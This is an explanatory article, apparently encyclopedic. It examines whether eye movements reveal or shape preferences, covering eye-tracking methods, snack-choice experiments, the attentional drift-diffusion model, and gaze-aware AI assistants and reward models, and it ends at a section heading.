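# Does Where People Look Reveal What They Want or Shape It?

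## Eye movements, choices and preferences

Eye tracking measures where a person is looking. Researchers have used it for more than a century, in fields from linguistics to neuroscience, and manufacturers now put eye trackers into some headsets and glasses. An AI system with access to such a device can try to infer what its user likes from what they look at, without asking. The idea has some support, since people tend to choose whatever they looked at for longer. But looking and choosing are linked for several reasons, only some of which involve what the person wanted beforehand.

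Suppose someone wearing glasses with a built-in AI assistant looks back and forth between a bag of pretzels and a chocolate bar. The wearer looks at the pretzels for a total of 1.8 seconds and at the chocolate for 1.2 seconds. The assistant infers that the wearer wants the pretzels and suggests them next time.

In *From Gaze to Guidance*, Danry, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built to help people with difficult texts. It uses research glasses that film both the scene and the wearer's eyes. Software marked the wearer's gaze on the video with a red dot, and every half second a language model named the word or object under the dot. The researchers warn that the same look can come from confusion, curiosity, familiarity or planning, so they treat gaze as probabilistic evidence of a person's mental state.

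### Four reasons for a longer look

The pretzels could have got their extra 0.6 seconds in at least four ways.

People look at what they want, so perhaps the wearer looked at the pretzels because they wanted them more. In that case, the assistant is right.

Alternatively, the display may have drawn the eyes. *You Eat with Your Eyes*, a study of food choice, lists colour, size and texture among the features that catch attention automatically. In *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010) showed students pairs of snacks in random positions, and the students looked first at the left-hand snack 74% of the time. Because the positions were random, this habit doesn't indicate which snack anyone liked. If the pretzels got their extra time because they were on the left or in a brighter bag, the assistant can't infer a preference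 from it.

A third possibility is that looking changes the choice. In the best-known version of this idea, the attentional drift-diffusion model, evidence for each option builds up over time, and an option counts for less while the person isn't looking at it. If something like this is true, a wearer whose eyes happen to rest on the pretzels becomes more likely to take them. The assistant would then predict the purchase correctly but could still be wrong about the preference, because the same wearer might have taken the chocolate if it had been easier to see.

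Finally, the wearer may have already decided, and the eyes may be following the choice. Because eyes move faster than hands, people tend to look at the snack they have chosen during the short gap before they pick it up or press a button. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, a reanalysis of six earlier food-choice experiments, argues that much of the link between gaze and choice arises in this gap. That would also help explain the gaze cascade, the gradual shift of gaze towards the option a person is about to choose. Suppose the wearer looked at each snack for 1.2 seconds, settled on the pretzels, and kept looking at them for another 0.6 seconds while reaching out. The totals are again 1.8 and 1.2 seconds. The assistant has the choice right, but it has only watched the wearer carry it out. If it later treats the purchase as more evidence for the same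 conclusion, it will be counting the same event twice.

A causal diagram shows the four routes together. An arrow means that changing what is on the left, while holding everything else fixed, would change what is on the right.

- value → early looking
- display → early looking
- early looking → decision
- value → decision
- decision → late looking
- decision → taking the snack

Looking appears twice in the diagram, before and after the decision, because it continues over time. If it appeared only once, the diagram would contain a loop in which looking causes the decision and the decision causes looking. "Decision" here means the moment when the wearer silently settles on a snack, which a camera cannot record. The eye tracker records early and late looking as one continuous stream, so adding up the seconds combines the two.

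The assistant is trying to infer value from looking. Value can affect looking directly or through the decision. The display also affects where people look, and may influence the decision that way. So even taking the pretzels, which seems like much firmer evidence than a glance, could partly reflect the shelf display. How much depends on how strongly early looking affects the decision, and researchers disagree about that. Krajbich and his co-authors thought the effect was probably real, but wrote that their own data could not establish it.

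### What an eye tracker measures

Most eye trackers work by filming the eye. A small infrared lamp makes a reflection on the cornea, and software locates that reflection and the pupil in the image. To calibrate the tracker before recording, the person looks at a few targets in known positions, which lets the software work out how images of the eye correspond to directions of gaze. In glasses, the cameras are in the frame and point inwards. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes keeping the calibration valid from one wearing to the next as a recurring problem, which is plausible because people take glasses off and put them back on throughout the day.

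The result is a long list of gaze points, 50 per second in the snack experiment with the students. Interpreting the list requires knowing how eyes move. Only a small region at the centre of the retina, the fovea, sees fine detail, so people point it at one thing after another. A fixation is a short period when the eyes rest on one spot, and a saccade is the quick jump to the next.

Software usually separates fixations from saccades by speed. If the gaze point moves faster than some threshold, the program labels that stretch a saccade, and it labels slower stretches fixations. There is no agreed threshold, and Laborde, Roques and colleagues (2025), in *Vision toolkit part 2. features and metrics for assessing oculomotor signal*, note that different settings can turn the same recording into different sequences of events. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking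 part 2*, are less concerned about the choice of algorithm, provided that it is sensitive enough and that researchers set sensible minimums, above 60 milliseconds for a fixation and above one degree of visual angle for a saccade.

To link gaze to objects, the researcher or a program then draws a boundary around each snack and measures how long the gaze point is inside it. Dwell time is the total time a person looks at an option during one decision (some authors use "dwell" for a single visit instead). Gaze share is the fraction of looking time that one option receives. The pretzels had a dwell time of 1.8 seconds out of 3, so their gaze share was 0.6.

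If the boundary drawn around an object is too tight, it misses real looks, and if it is too generous, it picks up looks at the neighbouring object. This hardly matters with two large pictures far apart on a laboratory screen, but it can matter with products on a shelf. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025) defines an eye tracker's accuracy as the distance between estimated and true gaze locations, in degrees. At a distance of one metre, an error of three degrees moves the estimated point by about five centimetres, which is enough to record a look at the pretzels as a look at the chocolate.

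Researchers also have to decide how to treat missing data. When Krajbich's eye tracker lost the eyes between two looks at the same snack, the researchers counted the gap as time spent looking at that snack. They discarded gaps between looks at different snacks. These rules are reasonable, but they mean that dwell times depend partly on the researchers' judgement.

Even a perfect recording of gaze can miss where someone's attention is, because people can attend to something at the edge of their vision without moving their eyes. Psychologists call this covert attention. The wearer might stare at the pretzels while thinking about the chocolate. Hooge and colleagues quote the reading researcher Keith Rayner's view that, most of the time, gaze and attention are in the same place or attention has moved slightly ahead to where the eyes will land next. So gaze is probably a decent stand-in for attention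 when someone is choosing between two snacks.

Attention does not necessarily indicate liking. In *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, Resulbegoviq, Hlebec and colleagues (2026) reviewed 23 eye-tracking studies with 778 participants and found that longer viewing went with difficulty, uncertainty or checking more often than with preference. Those studies compared AI-generated texts, images and videos with other material, so the result does not directly apply to choosing snacks. Something similar could happen there, though. A wearer with a nut allergy may spend a long time checking the small print on a chocolate bar for nuts, then put it back.

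### The food-choice task

Most of the evidence about gaze and preference comes from experiments that follow the pattern of a study by Krajbich and colleagues. The researchers recruited 39 students at the California Institute of Technology who regularly ate snacks like crisps and candy bars and were not on a diet. The students ate nothing for three hours beforehand so they would care about the food.

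In the first stage, the students saw 70 foods one at a time and used a slider from −10 to 10 to rate how much they would like to eat each one at the end of the experiment. The researchers then dropped every food with a negative rating. They did not tell the students about this rule in advance because it might have changed their ratings.

In the second stage, each student made 100 choices between pairs of the remaining foods. Before each pair appeared, the student had to look at the centre of the screen for two seconds, so that their gaze always started from the same place. Pictures of the two foods then appeared on the left and right, and the student looked at them for as long as they liked before choosing with an arrow key. The ratings of the two foods differed by at most five points, so that few of the choices were trivial. At the end, the researchers picked one trial at random, and the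 student stayed for half an hour and ate the food they had chosen in it. Because any trial could be picked, the students had a reason to take every choice seriously.

Later experiments kept this outline and changed the details. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* reanalyses six of them, which used between 70 and 147 foods and had each person make between 100 and 240 choices. Two replace the liking scale with an auction. The participant states the most they would pay for a snack, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the bid, the participant buys the snack at that price. The bid determines whether they buy but not the price they pay, so they gain nothing by bidding above or below what the snack is worth to them.

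The task is much more controlled than the scene with the glasses. It has two options, shown as pictures of equal size in random positions, and an independent measure of how much the person likes each food. The assistant has none of these unless someone arranges them.

### Value, rating and choice

Value is how much a person wants an option. A rating is what they report on the slider when asked, and a choice is what they take when they have to pick. Nobody observes value directly, so ratings and choices are only evidence about it, and they do not always agree. The students chose the snack they had rated higher only 78% of the time.

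In the other 22%, the person may have mistakenly taken a snack they wanted less. The rating may also have been off, since it is hard to say whether pretzels are a 4 or a 5. Or the person may have considered different things on the two occasions, such as taste when rating the snack and how filling it was when choosing. In the last two cases, a choice that looks inconsistent may be what the person wanted.

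*An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* notes that in the original experiment, people more often chose the snack they had looked at for longer, even when they had given both snacks the same rating. Value could still explain this result, because snacks with equal ratings can differ in value. Suppose a student rates both snacks 5, but that afternoon the pretzels are really worth 5.5 to them and the chocolate 4.5. The pretzels' higher value could lead the student both to look at them for longer and to choose them, even if looking had no influence on the decision. Researchers who want to show that looking affects choice therefore can't assume that controlling for ratings also controls for value.

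### Learning from comparisons

AI developers face a similar problem when they train systems on human judgements. People find it hard to give an answer from a chatbot a score out of ten and stick to the same standard all day, but they can usually say which of two answers is better. So developers collect many such comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second model that assigns a score to any output. A common recipe assumes that the probability of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

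P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give each option a 50% probability of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises it to about 73%. If people pick A over B 78 times in 100, the best-fitting lead is about 1.27 points. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the recorded comparisons as closely as possible. The developers then train the main system to produce outputs that score highly.

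The same arithmetic works for snacks, whether a person states the comparisons or the assistant logs "pretzels over chocolate" whenever the pretzels get more dwell time. In the second case, the reward model learns to predict which snack will get more dwell time, so its scores measure wanting only to the extent that dwell time does. If pretzels always sit on the left and people look longer at whatever is on the left, pretzels will score higher even among wearers who have no preference between the two. Collecting more glances at the same shelf will not correct this bias.

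## What current systems infer from gaze

Most gaze-aware systems built so far do not try to learn what people like. If the wearer of the glasses looks at the pretzels and asks, "How much salt is in this?", the assistant has to work out what "this" refers to. If the wearer then reads the same line of the ingredients list three times, the assistant might guess that they don't know one of the words. It can make both guesses without knowing whether the wearer wants any pretzels. Researchers use words like "intent" and "interest" for all of these inferences, which makes them sound more alike than they are.

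### Which object a person means

*Gazeify Then Voiceify* (Zhang, Todi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta system for glasses with a camera but no display. The user looks at an object and pinches. Software groups the most recent gaze points by colour, depth, position and speed, takes the largest group as the target, and outlines the object there. A language model then describes the object aloud, for instance as the cup to the left of the gold album, and the user can correct mistakes in ordinary words.

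Gaze alone picked the right object in 53% of trials. Spoken corrections fixed 58% of the remaining errors, bringing the total to about 80%. Small objects, cluttered scenes, and large objects with a complicated structure caused errors. Sometimes the user had also looked away before pinching.

These are mostly measurement errors. The user knows the right answer and finds out within seconds whether the glasses got it. Looking longer at the wrong cup doesn't make it the one the user meant, so looking is unlikely to change the answer. Other systems reduce the errors by adding evidence. Gao and colleagues describe one, GazePointAR, that combines gaze with hand pointing, speech and recent dialogue. One weakness is that it captures gaze at only a single moment.

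Gaze can also clarify an ambiguous action. In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019) asked people to show a robot where to put a ladle. One instruction was to place it to the left of a red plate, and another was to place it to the right of a yellow bowl. A ladle in the gap between the plate and the bowl satisfied both, so its final position didn't reveal which instruction the person was following. On a single-step task, adding gaze to an algorithm that infers goals from demonstrations reduced the shortfall in the robot's learned behaviour by 67% when people demonstrated with their own hands, and by 54% when they moved the robot's arm. Saran and colleagues call this "reward inference", but the reward was an instruction from the researchers, so participants didn't need to want the ladle there themselves.

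### Anticipating a request

Predicting what someone will ask for is closer to inferring a preference. In *Using gaze patterns to predict task intent in collaboration*, Huang, Andrist and colleagues (2015) paired up 26 strangers to make toy sandwiches. One person, the customer, asked for 15 ingredients, one at a time, from the 23 on a table, and the other added them to the bread. Both wore eye-tracking glasses. The researchers tested how well software could predict each request from the customer's gaze before the customer spoke.

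Guessing that a customer would request the ingredient they had looked at last was right 65% of the time, compared with 4% to 11% for a random guess. A model that also used the number and length of earlier glances was right 76% of the time. When the model was right, its prediction stopped changing an average of 1.8 seconds before the customer spoke, roughly halfway through the time customers took to make a request (about 3.8 seconds).

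Huang and Mutlu (2016), in *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, went on to build a robot that plans its actions around what it expects its human partner to do. Such a robot can help by reaching for the onions early, whether the customer likes them or is running out of other ingredients to order. With 15 requests to make from 23 ingredients, customers probably made some of the later ones for ingredients that weren't favourites.

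Huang and colleagues examined 62 wrong predictions of which ingredient a customer would request. In 23 of them, the tracker recorded no earlier look at the ingredient the customer went on to request. The researchers suggest that some of these customers had already chosen it during an earlier round. In other cases, the customer looked longer and more often at one ingredient and then asked for another, so the longest look was sometimes misleading even for predicting the next few seconds of behaviour.

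### What a person finds difficult

The reading assistant built by Danry and colleagues looks for signs of difficulty, such as rereading a sentence. In their study, 36 people each read one passage with the gaze-aware assistant and another with a version that predicted the hard parts from the text alone. After talking with the assistant, readers answered 96.3% of factual recall questions correctly with the gaze-aware version and 88.9% with the other. Each passage had only three such questions, so the gain was about one extra correct answer for every four or five readers. Scores on definitions and deeper understanding rose by less, and those differences could easily have been due to chance.

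Readers rated the gaze-based account of their difficulties as more accurate, at 5.5 out of 7 against 4.3, but it still contained mistakes. One participant complained that the assistant treated rereading as a sign of difficulty when "those were the parts I understood the best". Another had skimmed a passage because the topic was familiar, and the assistant took the skimming to mean that they needed more help with the passage.

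A long look is therefore just as ambiguous here as it is with snacks. But looking at a hard word doesn't usually make it harder, and a test can check what the reader understood without using gaze. The assistant can also ask the reader, and Danry and colleagues instructed theirs to hedge its guesses and confirm them before explaining anything.

*GazeMind* (2026) describes a system, developed partly at Meta, that uses gaze to estimate mental effort as low, moderate or high. Such inferences depend heavily on the task, because short fixations can mean that someone is skimming an easy text or working hard to follow several moving things in a game. A general-purpose language model given the gaze measurements and their definitions was right 39.6% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Adding rules for each task, a profile of each user and labelled examples from similar users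 raised this to 62.7%. The evaluation used recordings from 152 people, with separate groups for building and testing the system.

*GazeSummary* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used gaze to personalise summaries. Before reading a passage, each of the ten participants learned which topic they would write about. One task was to prepare notes on parasitism and ignore other relationships between species. The system gave a language model the text and a heatmap, a picture of the page with warmer colours where the reader had looked for longer. Participants found the resulting summaries more useful than generic ones, and getting them took less effort than typing in what they wanted covered. But most ranked the typed version first overall because it gave them a stronger sense of control.

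This worked because the assignment guided where the readers looked. An assistant that stored the same heatmap as evidence that the readers like parasites would be making a different inference, and probably a wrong one.

Much of this research relies on equipment that most consumers don't have. In early 2026, Ding and colleagues wrote that gaze tracking was quickly becoming standard in mixed-reality headsets, but that no affordable smart glasses included it. They used a tracker fixed below a laptop screen. Danry's group and the GazeMind researchers used Meta's Aria research glasses. Ding and colleagues also warn that trackers in glasses may drift over a long session and register a line of text next to the one being read.

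### Preferences between AI-generated images

*Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gaze reveals a preference in the kind of task that developers use to collect comparisons for reward models. Thirty people each judged 60 pairs of images, for 1,800 trials in all. Each trial showed a text prompt and two images that AI systems had generated from it, placed left and right at random. Participants had no time limit and took 11 seconds on average to choose. They pressed an arrow key for the image they preferred, then rated their confidence as low, medium or high.

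The researchers extracted 23 gaze measures from each trial and trained a classifier to predict the choice. They always tested it on people who were not in its training data.

| Gaze measures given to the classifier | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| First fixation only | about 50% (chance) |
| All measures except the last fixation | 67.6% |
| All measures | 75.1% |
| Last fixation only | 76% |

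Where the person looked first did not help predict their choice, which is unsurprising because they had hardly seen either image by then.

The last fixation, by contrast, gave the classifier nearly all the information it could use, and adding the other measures did not improve its predictions. A system could have ignored the first ten seconds of a typical trial and done equally well by checking only where the person was looking just before the key press. By then, the person may already have decided and be looking at the chosen image while pressing the key.

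The 67.6% figure is harder to interpret. Papadopoulos and colleagues take it as evidence that gaze favours the chosen image throughout the trial, not only at the end. But they removed only the measure of where the last fixation fell. Total dwell time, the number of fixations and the number of return visits still include the final moments.

The final moments before the key press could be enough to explain the result. On average, participants looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13, so the chosen image received only 52% of the gaze time. Over the last four seconds, gaze was split almost evenly between the images until about one second before the key press, and then the chosen image's share climbed to about 80%.

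If the climb was steady and the eyes were on one image or the other for the whole of the last second, the chosen image would have received an average of 65% of that second and the other 35%, a gap of 0.30 seconds. The gap for the entire trial was only 0.17 seconds. Looks at the prompt and jumps between fixations would have taken up some of the last second, but even if only 57% of it went to the images, the gap would still be 0.17 seconds. To find out whether earlier looking predicts the choice, the researchers would need to recalculate the measures without the last second.

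The difference in dwell time, averaged over each person's trials, was very consistent across participants. In a single trial, it is shorter than a typical fixation, so an assistant watching one decision would have trouble distinguishing it from noise.

The snack experiments measured how much people liked each food before they chose, but this experiment had no separate rating of the images. The classifier's score therefore measures how well gaze predicts a key press. If one image had brighter colours that both held people's eyes and swayed their choice, a correct prediction would count towards the classifier's score even though it hadn't detected anything the person wanted beforehand.

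### Confidence may be easier to detect

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried to predict whether a person would report high confidence. The best single measure was the number of times the eyes switched between the two images, which predicted correctly in 66.1% of trials. Response time alone was correct in 58.1%, and always guessing "not high" would have been correct in 55.0%. Combining all the gaze measures was less accurate than counting switches alone, at 62.4%.

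People switched between images 0.38 times per second when their confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high. Over 11 seconds, that is a small difference, about 4.2 switches against 3.4. But unlike the late shift towards the chosen image, switches can build up over the whole comparison, and counting them doesn't require knowing which image the person favours. The late shift looked much the same at every level of confidence.

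The researchers suggest that developers could give confident judgements more weight when training a reward model, or drop the uncertain ones. This could help if people are uncertain because they were careless, but could do harm if the two images are about equally good. Suppose 100 people compare two such images and split 55 to 45. Under the formula in the previous section, the best-fitting lead is 0.2 points. If the developers keep only 20 confident judgements, and those happen to split 15 to 5, the lead becomes 1.1 points, and the reward model would learn a clear preference where people were almost evenly divided.

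### Predicting choices between faces

In *Enhancing Preference Detection using Eye Movement Cascade and Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, Wu, Tsaryk and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures for predicting choices. They reused recordings from an older experiment in which 12 people saw pairs of computer-generated faces and chose the more attractive one. They trained five kinds of classifier and combined them in various ways. They then had each classifier and combination rank 144 test trials, and counted how many of the top 70 were correct. The best single classifier got 63 right, and the best combination got 65.

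One of the five gaze measures was the time spent on each face during the last 200 milliseconds of the trial. A fixation typically lasts between 100 and 500 milliseconds, so this measure roughly records which face the person looked at last. Another measure, total looking time, also includes those 200 milliseconds. The high score is therefore weak evidence that gaze reveals a preference while someone is still deciding.

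The improvement from combining classifiers, two extra correct answers, could also easily be luck, because Wu and colleagues evaluated more than 150 combinations on the same 144 trials and highlighted the best. They hope to apply the method to product images and online shopping, but a shop that wanted to help a customer decide would need a signal well before the last fifth of a second.

### Reward models with gaze

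Earlier work added gaze to reward models without tracking anyone's eyes while they judged answers. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called GazeReward, which uses existing models that predict how people read. Other researchers had trained these models on eye-tracking recordings of people reading ordinary English text. Given a chatbot's answer, the models estimate measures such as how long a typical reader would spend on each word. GazeReward converts these estimates into a form the reward model can process and supplies them along with the text.

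In one set of experiments, the reward model was built on Meta's Llama 3 8B language model. The best version of the added features raised its accuracy at picking the preferred answer in comparisons from 65.5% to 71.5% on one dataset, and from 53.3%, barely better than chance, to 62.4% on a second. Accuracy also improved with other language models.

But these gains are hard to interpret as evidence of what the judges wanted, because the estimated reading times depend only on the text and would be identical for a judge who loved an answer and one who hated it. The estimates may help by marking words that readers tend to slow down on, which could be a useful summary of how a text is written. The method also can't show whether looking caused the judgement, because it doesn't record the judge's gaze.

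The students' habit of looking first at the left-hand snack contradicts another claim by Lopez-Cardona and colleagues, that eye tracking, unlike questionnaires and annotation, does not suffer from human biases. Predicting gaze with a model trained on other people's eye movements would not remove such habits, and the researchers acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that the prediction models reflect biases in their training data.

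*OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) presents eye movements recorded from people reading chatbot answers, which some of its contributors had named as a next step in earlier work. Anna Bondar and colleagues (2025) added eye-tracking data from reading to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. Their task was judging whether sentences are linguistically acceptable, which is quite different from learning what a particular person likes.

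According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, earlier studies of this kind either generated the gaze artificially or recorded people reading a single answer or several in sequence. Their own experiment showed both options at once, so it could capture people comparing them. They concluded that training a reward model on gaze alone, without asking people which option they prefer, may be premature. Their predictions were only modestly accurate, and participants' gaze shifted about a second before they gave their answers.

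## How looking could change a choice: the attentional drift-diffusion model

If looking longer at the pretzels makes the wearer more likely to take them, an assistant trying to learn what the wearer likes has to correct for that effect, which requires an estimate of its strength. The attentional drift-diffusion model (aDDM), which Krajbich and colleagues introduced alongside their snack experiment, provides one.

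### The model without gaze

Psychologists have long used the standard drift-diffusion model to explain quick decisions, such as whether a cloud of moving dots is drifting left or right. In the model, a person keeps a running total of noisy evidence and answers once the total goes far enough in one direction.

For two snacks, the total starts at 0. If it reaches +1, the person takes the snack on the left, and if it reaches −1, they take the one on the right. Every millisecond, it changes by a small amount:

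change = d(L − R) + noise

L and R are the values of the left and right snacks, which researchers take from ratings. The parameter d sets how quickly a difference in value turns into evidence, and d(L − R) is called the drift. The noise is a new random number each millisecond, drawn from a distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ.

The moving dots are noisy, but a picture of a chocolate bar stays the same, so the noise in a snack choice has to come from inside the person. Krajbich and colleagues suggest that the brain picks features of the snack one after another, partly at random, and recalls how good each has been in the past.

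Say the pretzels are on the left with a value of 4, and the chocolate is on the right with a value of 5. Krajbich and colleagues estimated d at 0.0002 per millisecond and σ at 0.02. The drift is then −0.0002 per millisecond, which over half a second moves the total a tenth of the way towards the chocolate. In the same half second, noise typically moves it by about 0.45 in one direction or the other (0.02 × √500). Someone who likes chocolate slightly more will therefore take the pretzels fairly often. With a constant drift and bounds at ±1, the chance is:

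P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × drift / σ²))

This comes to about 27%. With these estimates, 2d/σ² is exactly 1, so the formula simplifies to 1 / (1 + e^−(L − R)). Developers use the same formula to train reward models, with scores in place of ratings. Unlike that formula, the drift-diffusion model also describes how long the decision takes. When two snacks are close in value, the drift is weak and the total takes longer to reach a bound. In the snack experiment, each extra point of difference between the ratings shortened the response by about 0.2 seconds.

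### Adding gaze

The aDDM changes one thing. While a person looks at one option, the other counts for less:

- looking left: change = d(L − θR) + noise
- looking right: change = d(θL − R) + noise

The gaze discount, θ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies the value of the option the person is not looking at. If θ is 1, where the person looks has no effect, and the model is the same as the plain one. If θ is 0, an option contributes nothing while the person looks away from it. Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, compare this to the saying "out of sight, out of mind", although the unseen option still contributes something when θ is above 0.

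Krajbich and colleagues estimated the parameters from the even-numbered trials of all 39 students together. For each combination of parameter values, they simulated the model 1,000 times for every pair of ratings, taking the lengths of the looks from the real recordings. They picked the combination that made the students' choices and response times most probable. They kept the bounds at ±1 because the bounds only set the units. The best value of θ was 0.3, and versions with θ set to 1 or 0 fitted significantly worse. The researchers checked the model's predictions against the odd-numbered trials, which they had left out of the fitting.

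With θ at 0.3, the total moves by 0.0002 × (4 − 0.3 × 5) = +0.0005 per millisecond while the wearer looks at the pretzels, and by 0.0002 × (0.3 × 4 − 5) = −0.00076 while they look at the chocolate. The total moves towards the pretzels whenever the wearer looks at them, even though the wearer likes chocolate more. In the model, this happens whenever the worse snack's value divided by the better one's is larger than θ, and here that ratio is 0.8.

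### A worked example

To see how much this matters over a whole decision, let p be the gaze share of the left option. The wearer spends a fraction p of the time at the first rate and 1 − p at the second, so the average drift is:

average drift = d[L(θ + (1 − θ)p) − R(1 − (1 − θ)p)]

If the wearer divides their gaze evenly and θ is 0.3, both values get a weight of 0.65. The average drift is 0.0002 × 0.65 × (4 − 5) = −0.00013, and the formula above gives a 34% chance of taking the pretzels. If the wearer instead gives the pretzels 70% of their gaze, the pretzels' weight rises to 0.79 and the chocolate's falls to 0.51. The average drift becomes 0.0002 × (3.16 − 2.55) = +0.000122, and the chance of taking the pretzels rises to 65%.

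The table compares this with a θ of 0.9, which illustrates a weak gaze effect and does not come from an experiment.

| Gaze share of the pretzels | Chance of taking them, θ = 0.3 | Chance of taking them, θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 28% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 65% | 32% |

With θ at 0.3, a gaze share of about 0.60 for the pretzels cancels the chocolate's one-point advantage. The pretzels had that share in the opening example, where the wearer looked at them for 1.8 seconds out of 3. If the model and these settings were right, someone who preferred the chocolate by one point could have produced that recording and had about an even chance of taking the pretzels. With θ at 0.9, no gaze share cancels the advantage, and a wearer who looked only at the pretzels would still take them just 38% of the time.

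Gaze also has less effect when the options differ more in value. If the pretzels are worth only 1 and the chocolate still 5, raising the pretzels' gaze share from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts their chance of being chosen only from 7% to 15%, even with θ at 0.3. Falandays and colleagues make the general point that, unless the discount is severe, gaze plays a meaningful role in the model only when the two options are roughly equal in value.

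Averaging over gaze is an approximation. In the full model, the drift switches between two rates, and a decision of a couple of seconds includes only a few looks, so their order and timing matter. The gaze share also isn't fixed in advance. The decision ends when the total hits a bound, which usually happens during a look at the chosen snack and cuts that look short. The percentages therefore describe a person whose gaze alternates rapidly between the snacks in a fixed ratio. They aren't the percentages for all recorded trials in which the pretzels happened to get 70% of the gaze. To predict those, a researcher would have to simulate the decisions look by look, as Krajbich and colleagues did.

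### Patterns the model explains

Because the total tends to move towards whichever snack the person is looking at, it usually reaches a snack's bound while they are looking at that snack. People therefore tend to choose the option they looked at last, which is called the last-fixation bias. The exception is when the last-seen snack is much worse than the other one, because the total then moves away from it even while the person looks at it. Krajbich and colleagues found this pattern in their data, including the exception. They also found that last looks were shorter than those in the middle of a trial, as the model predicts if the decision interrupts them.

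Pleskac (2023) says models of this kind can explain the gaze cascade, among other patterns. If many decisions end while people are looking at the option they choose, then aligning trials by the moment of choice and averaging them will show gaze gradually shifting towards that option.

The model also predicts that people will choose the option they have looked at for longer, even after researchers account for the ratings, and that a longer first look at a snack will make people more likely to choose it. The students showed both patterns. But ratings are imperfect, as the first section explained, so a student might look longer at a snack because they like it more than their rating suggests.

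A difference between students is harder to explain away in the same way. Students who looked left first more often also tended to choose the left-hand snack more often, with a correlation of 0.38. The positions were random, so these students can't have liked the left-hand snacks better. But 39 people is a small sample for a correlation, and a general bias to the left, in both where people look and which key they press, would produce the same result even if looking had no effect on choice.

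Krajbich and colleagues also tested the reverse effect by simulating a model in which gaze does not influence the evidence, but a look at a snack lasts longer when the running total already favours that snack. They could adjust this model to reproduce the link between looking time and choice, but it then produced too many separate looks per trial. They called this comparison exploratory, and it tested only one simple form of the reversed account. A model in which the eyes turn to the chosen snack after the decision does better. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* shows that this model reproduces the last-fixation bias and the gaze cascade, and reports two predictions of the aDDM that fail.

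Related models can also handle choices among more than two options. In *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* (Molter, Thomas and colleagues, 2022), 40 people chose among three gambles, each with some probability of winning a sum of money. In some trials, one gamble was slightly worse than another in both probability and payout. People rarely chose the worse gamble, but its presence made them favour the one it resembled, which they also looked at slightly more. Many standard theories of choice can't explain this, because they assume that the ranking of two options doesn't depend on a third.

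A model that discounted each gamble's value while the person looked elsewhere fitted the choices best overall, although nobody had designed it to produce this effect. The model underestimated the effect in the people who showed it most strongly. It fitted their behaviour better when the researchers added a mechanism by which similar options suppress one another.

### Does looking multiply value or add to it?

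The aDDM makes a less obvious prediction about choices between two things a person likes a lot. Rearranging its equations separates the part of the drift that comes from gaze:

- looking left: d × [(1 + θ)/2 × (L − R) + (1 − θ)/2 × (L + R)]
- looking right: d × [(1 + θ)/2 × (L − R) − (1 − θ)/2 × (L + R)]

The first term depends on the difference between the two options' values and stays the same wherever the person looks. The second term, the effect of gaze, changes sign when the person looks from one option to the other, and it grows with the sum of the values.

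Take two snacks of equal value, with θ at 0.3. If both are worth 1, a look of 600 milliseconds moves the total by an average of 0.08, which is tiny compared with the noise. If both are worth 8, the same look moves it by 0.67, two-thirds of the way to a bound. People should therefore decide faster between two snacks they love than between two they barely care about. (The averaged formula misses this, because for equal values and evenly divided gaze it gives a drift of zero in both cases.)

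People do decide faster in such cases. Krajbich notes in Ohio State University's *What are you looking at* that this surprises some scientists, who expect people to decide quickly between things they feel neutral about because little depends on the outcome.

The effect of gaze might work differently, though. In 2014, James Cavanagh and colleagues proposed that looking adds a fixed amount of evidence, η, however much the person likes the option:

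- looking left: d(L − R) + η
- looking right: d(L − R) − η

In the multiplicative version, the aDDM, gaze has no effect on a choice between two snacks the person considers worthless, because there is no value to amplify. In the additive version, gaze affects that choice as much as any other. If the additive version is right, a display could sway choices even among things the wearer doesn't care about.

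*Gaze Amplifies Value in Decision Making*, published in 2019 by Stephanie Smith and Ian Krajbich, compares the two versions using data from six experiments. People chose between snacks in four of the experiments and between symbols they had learned to associate with rewards in the other two. In all six, people responded faster when the summed value of the options was higher, which the multiplicative version predicts and the simple additive version does not.

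Smith and Krajbich also checked whether gaze affected choice more when the option was worth more. It did in five of the six data sets, but in most of them the difference could have been due to chance, and it became clear only when they combined the data. The snack experiments supported the multiplicative version more strongly than the experiments with symbols, one of which came from Cavanagh's group. On most other measures, the two versions fitted about equally well.

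The speed of high-value choices is weaker evidence for an effect of gaze than it first appears, because it could have another cause. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* reproduces the speed-up with no effect of gaze on the decision. It assumes that evidence is noisier when the options are worth more, so the accumulated total reaches a bound sooner. Gluth and Ting, in *Domain-specific overall value effects on choice behaviors and eye-movements* (2023), also found that people chose the last-seen snack more often when the overall value was lower. If gaze multiplied value, they should have done so more often when it was higher.

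Both kinds of effect could exist together. *Improving Decision Making Models by Considering Attention Processes*, which Rieskamp and Hadian Rasanan presented at a 2023 conference, describes a model with both. The model outperformed models with only a multiplicative effect on three sets of food choices, including the original one from Krajbich and colleagues.

### Choosing between losses

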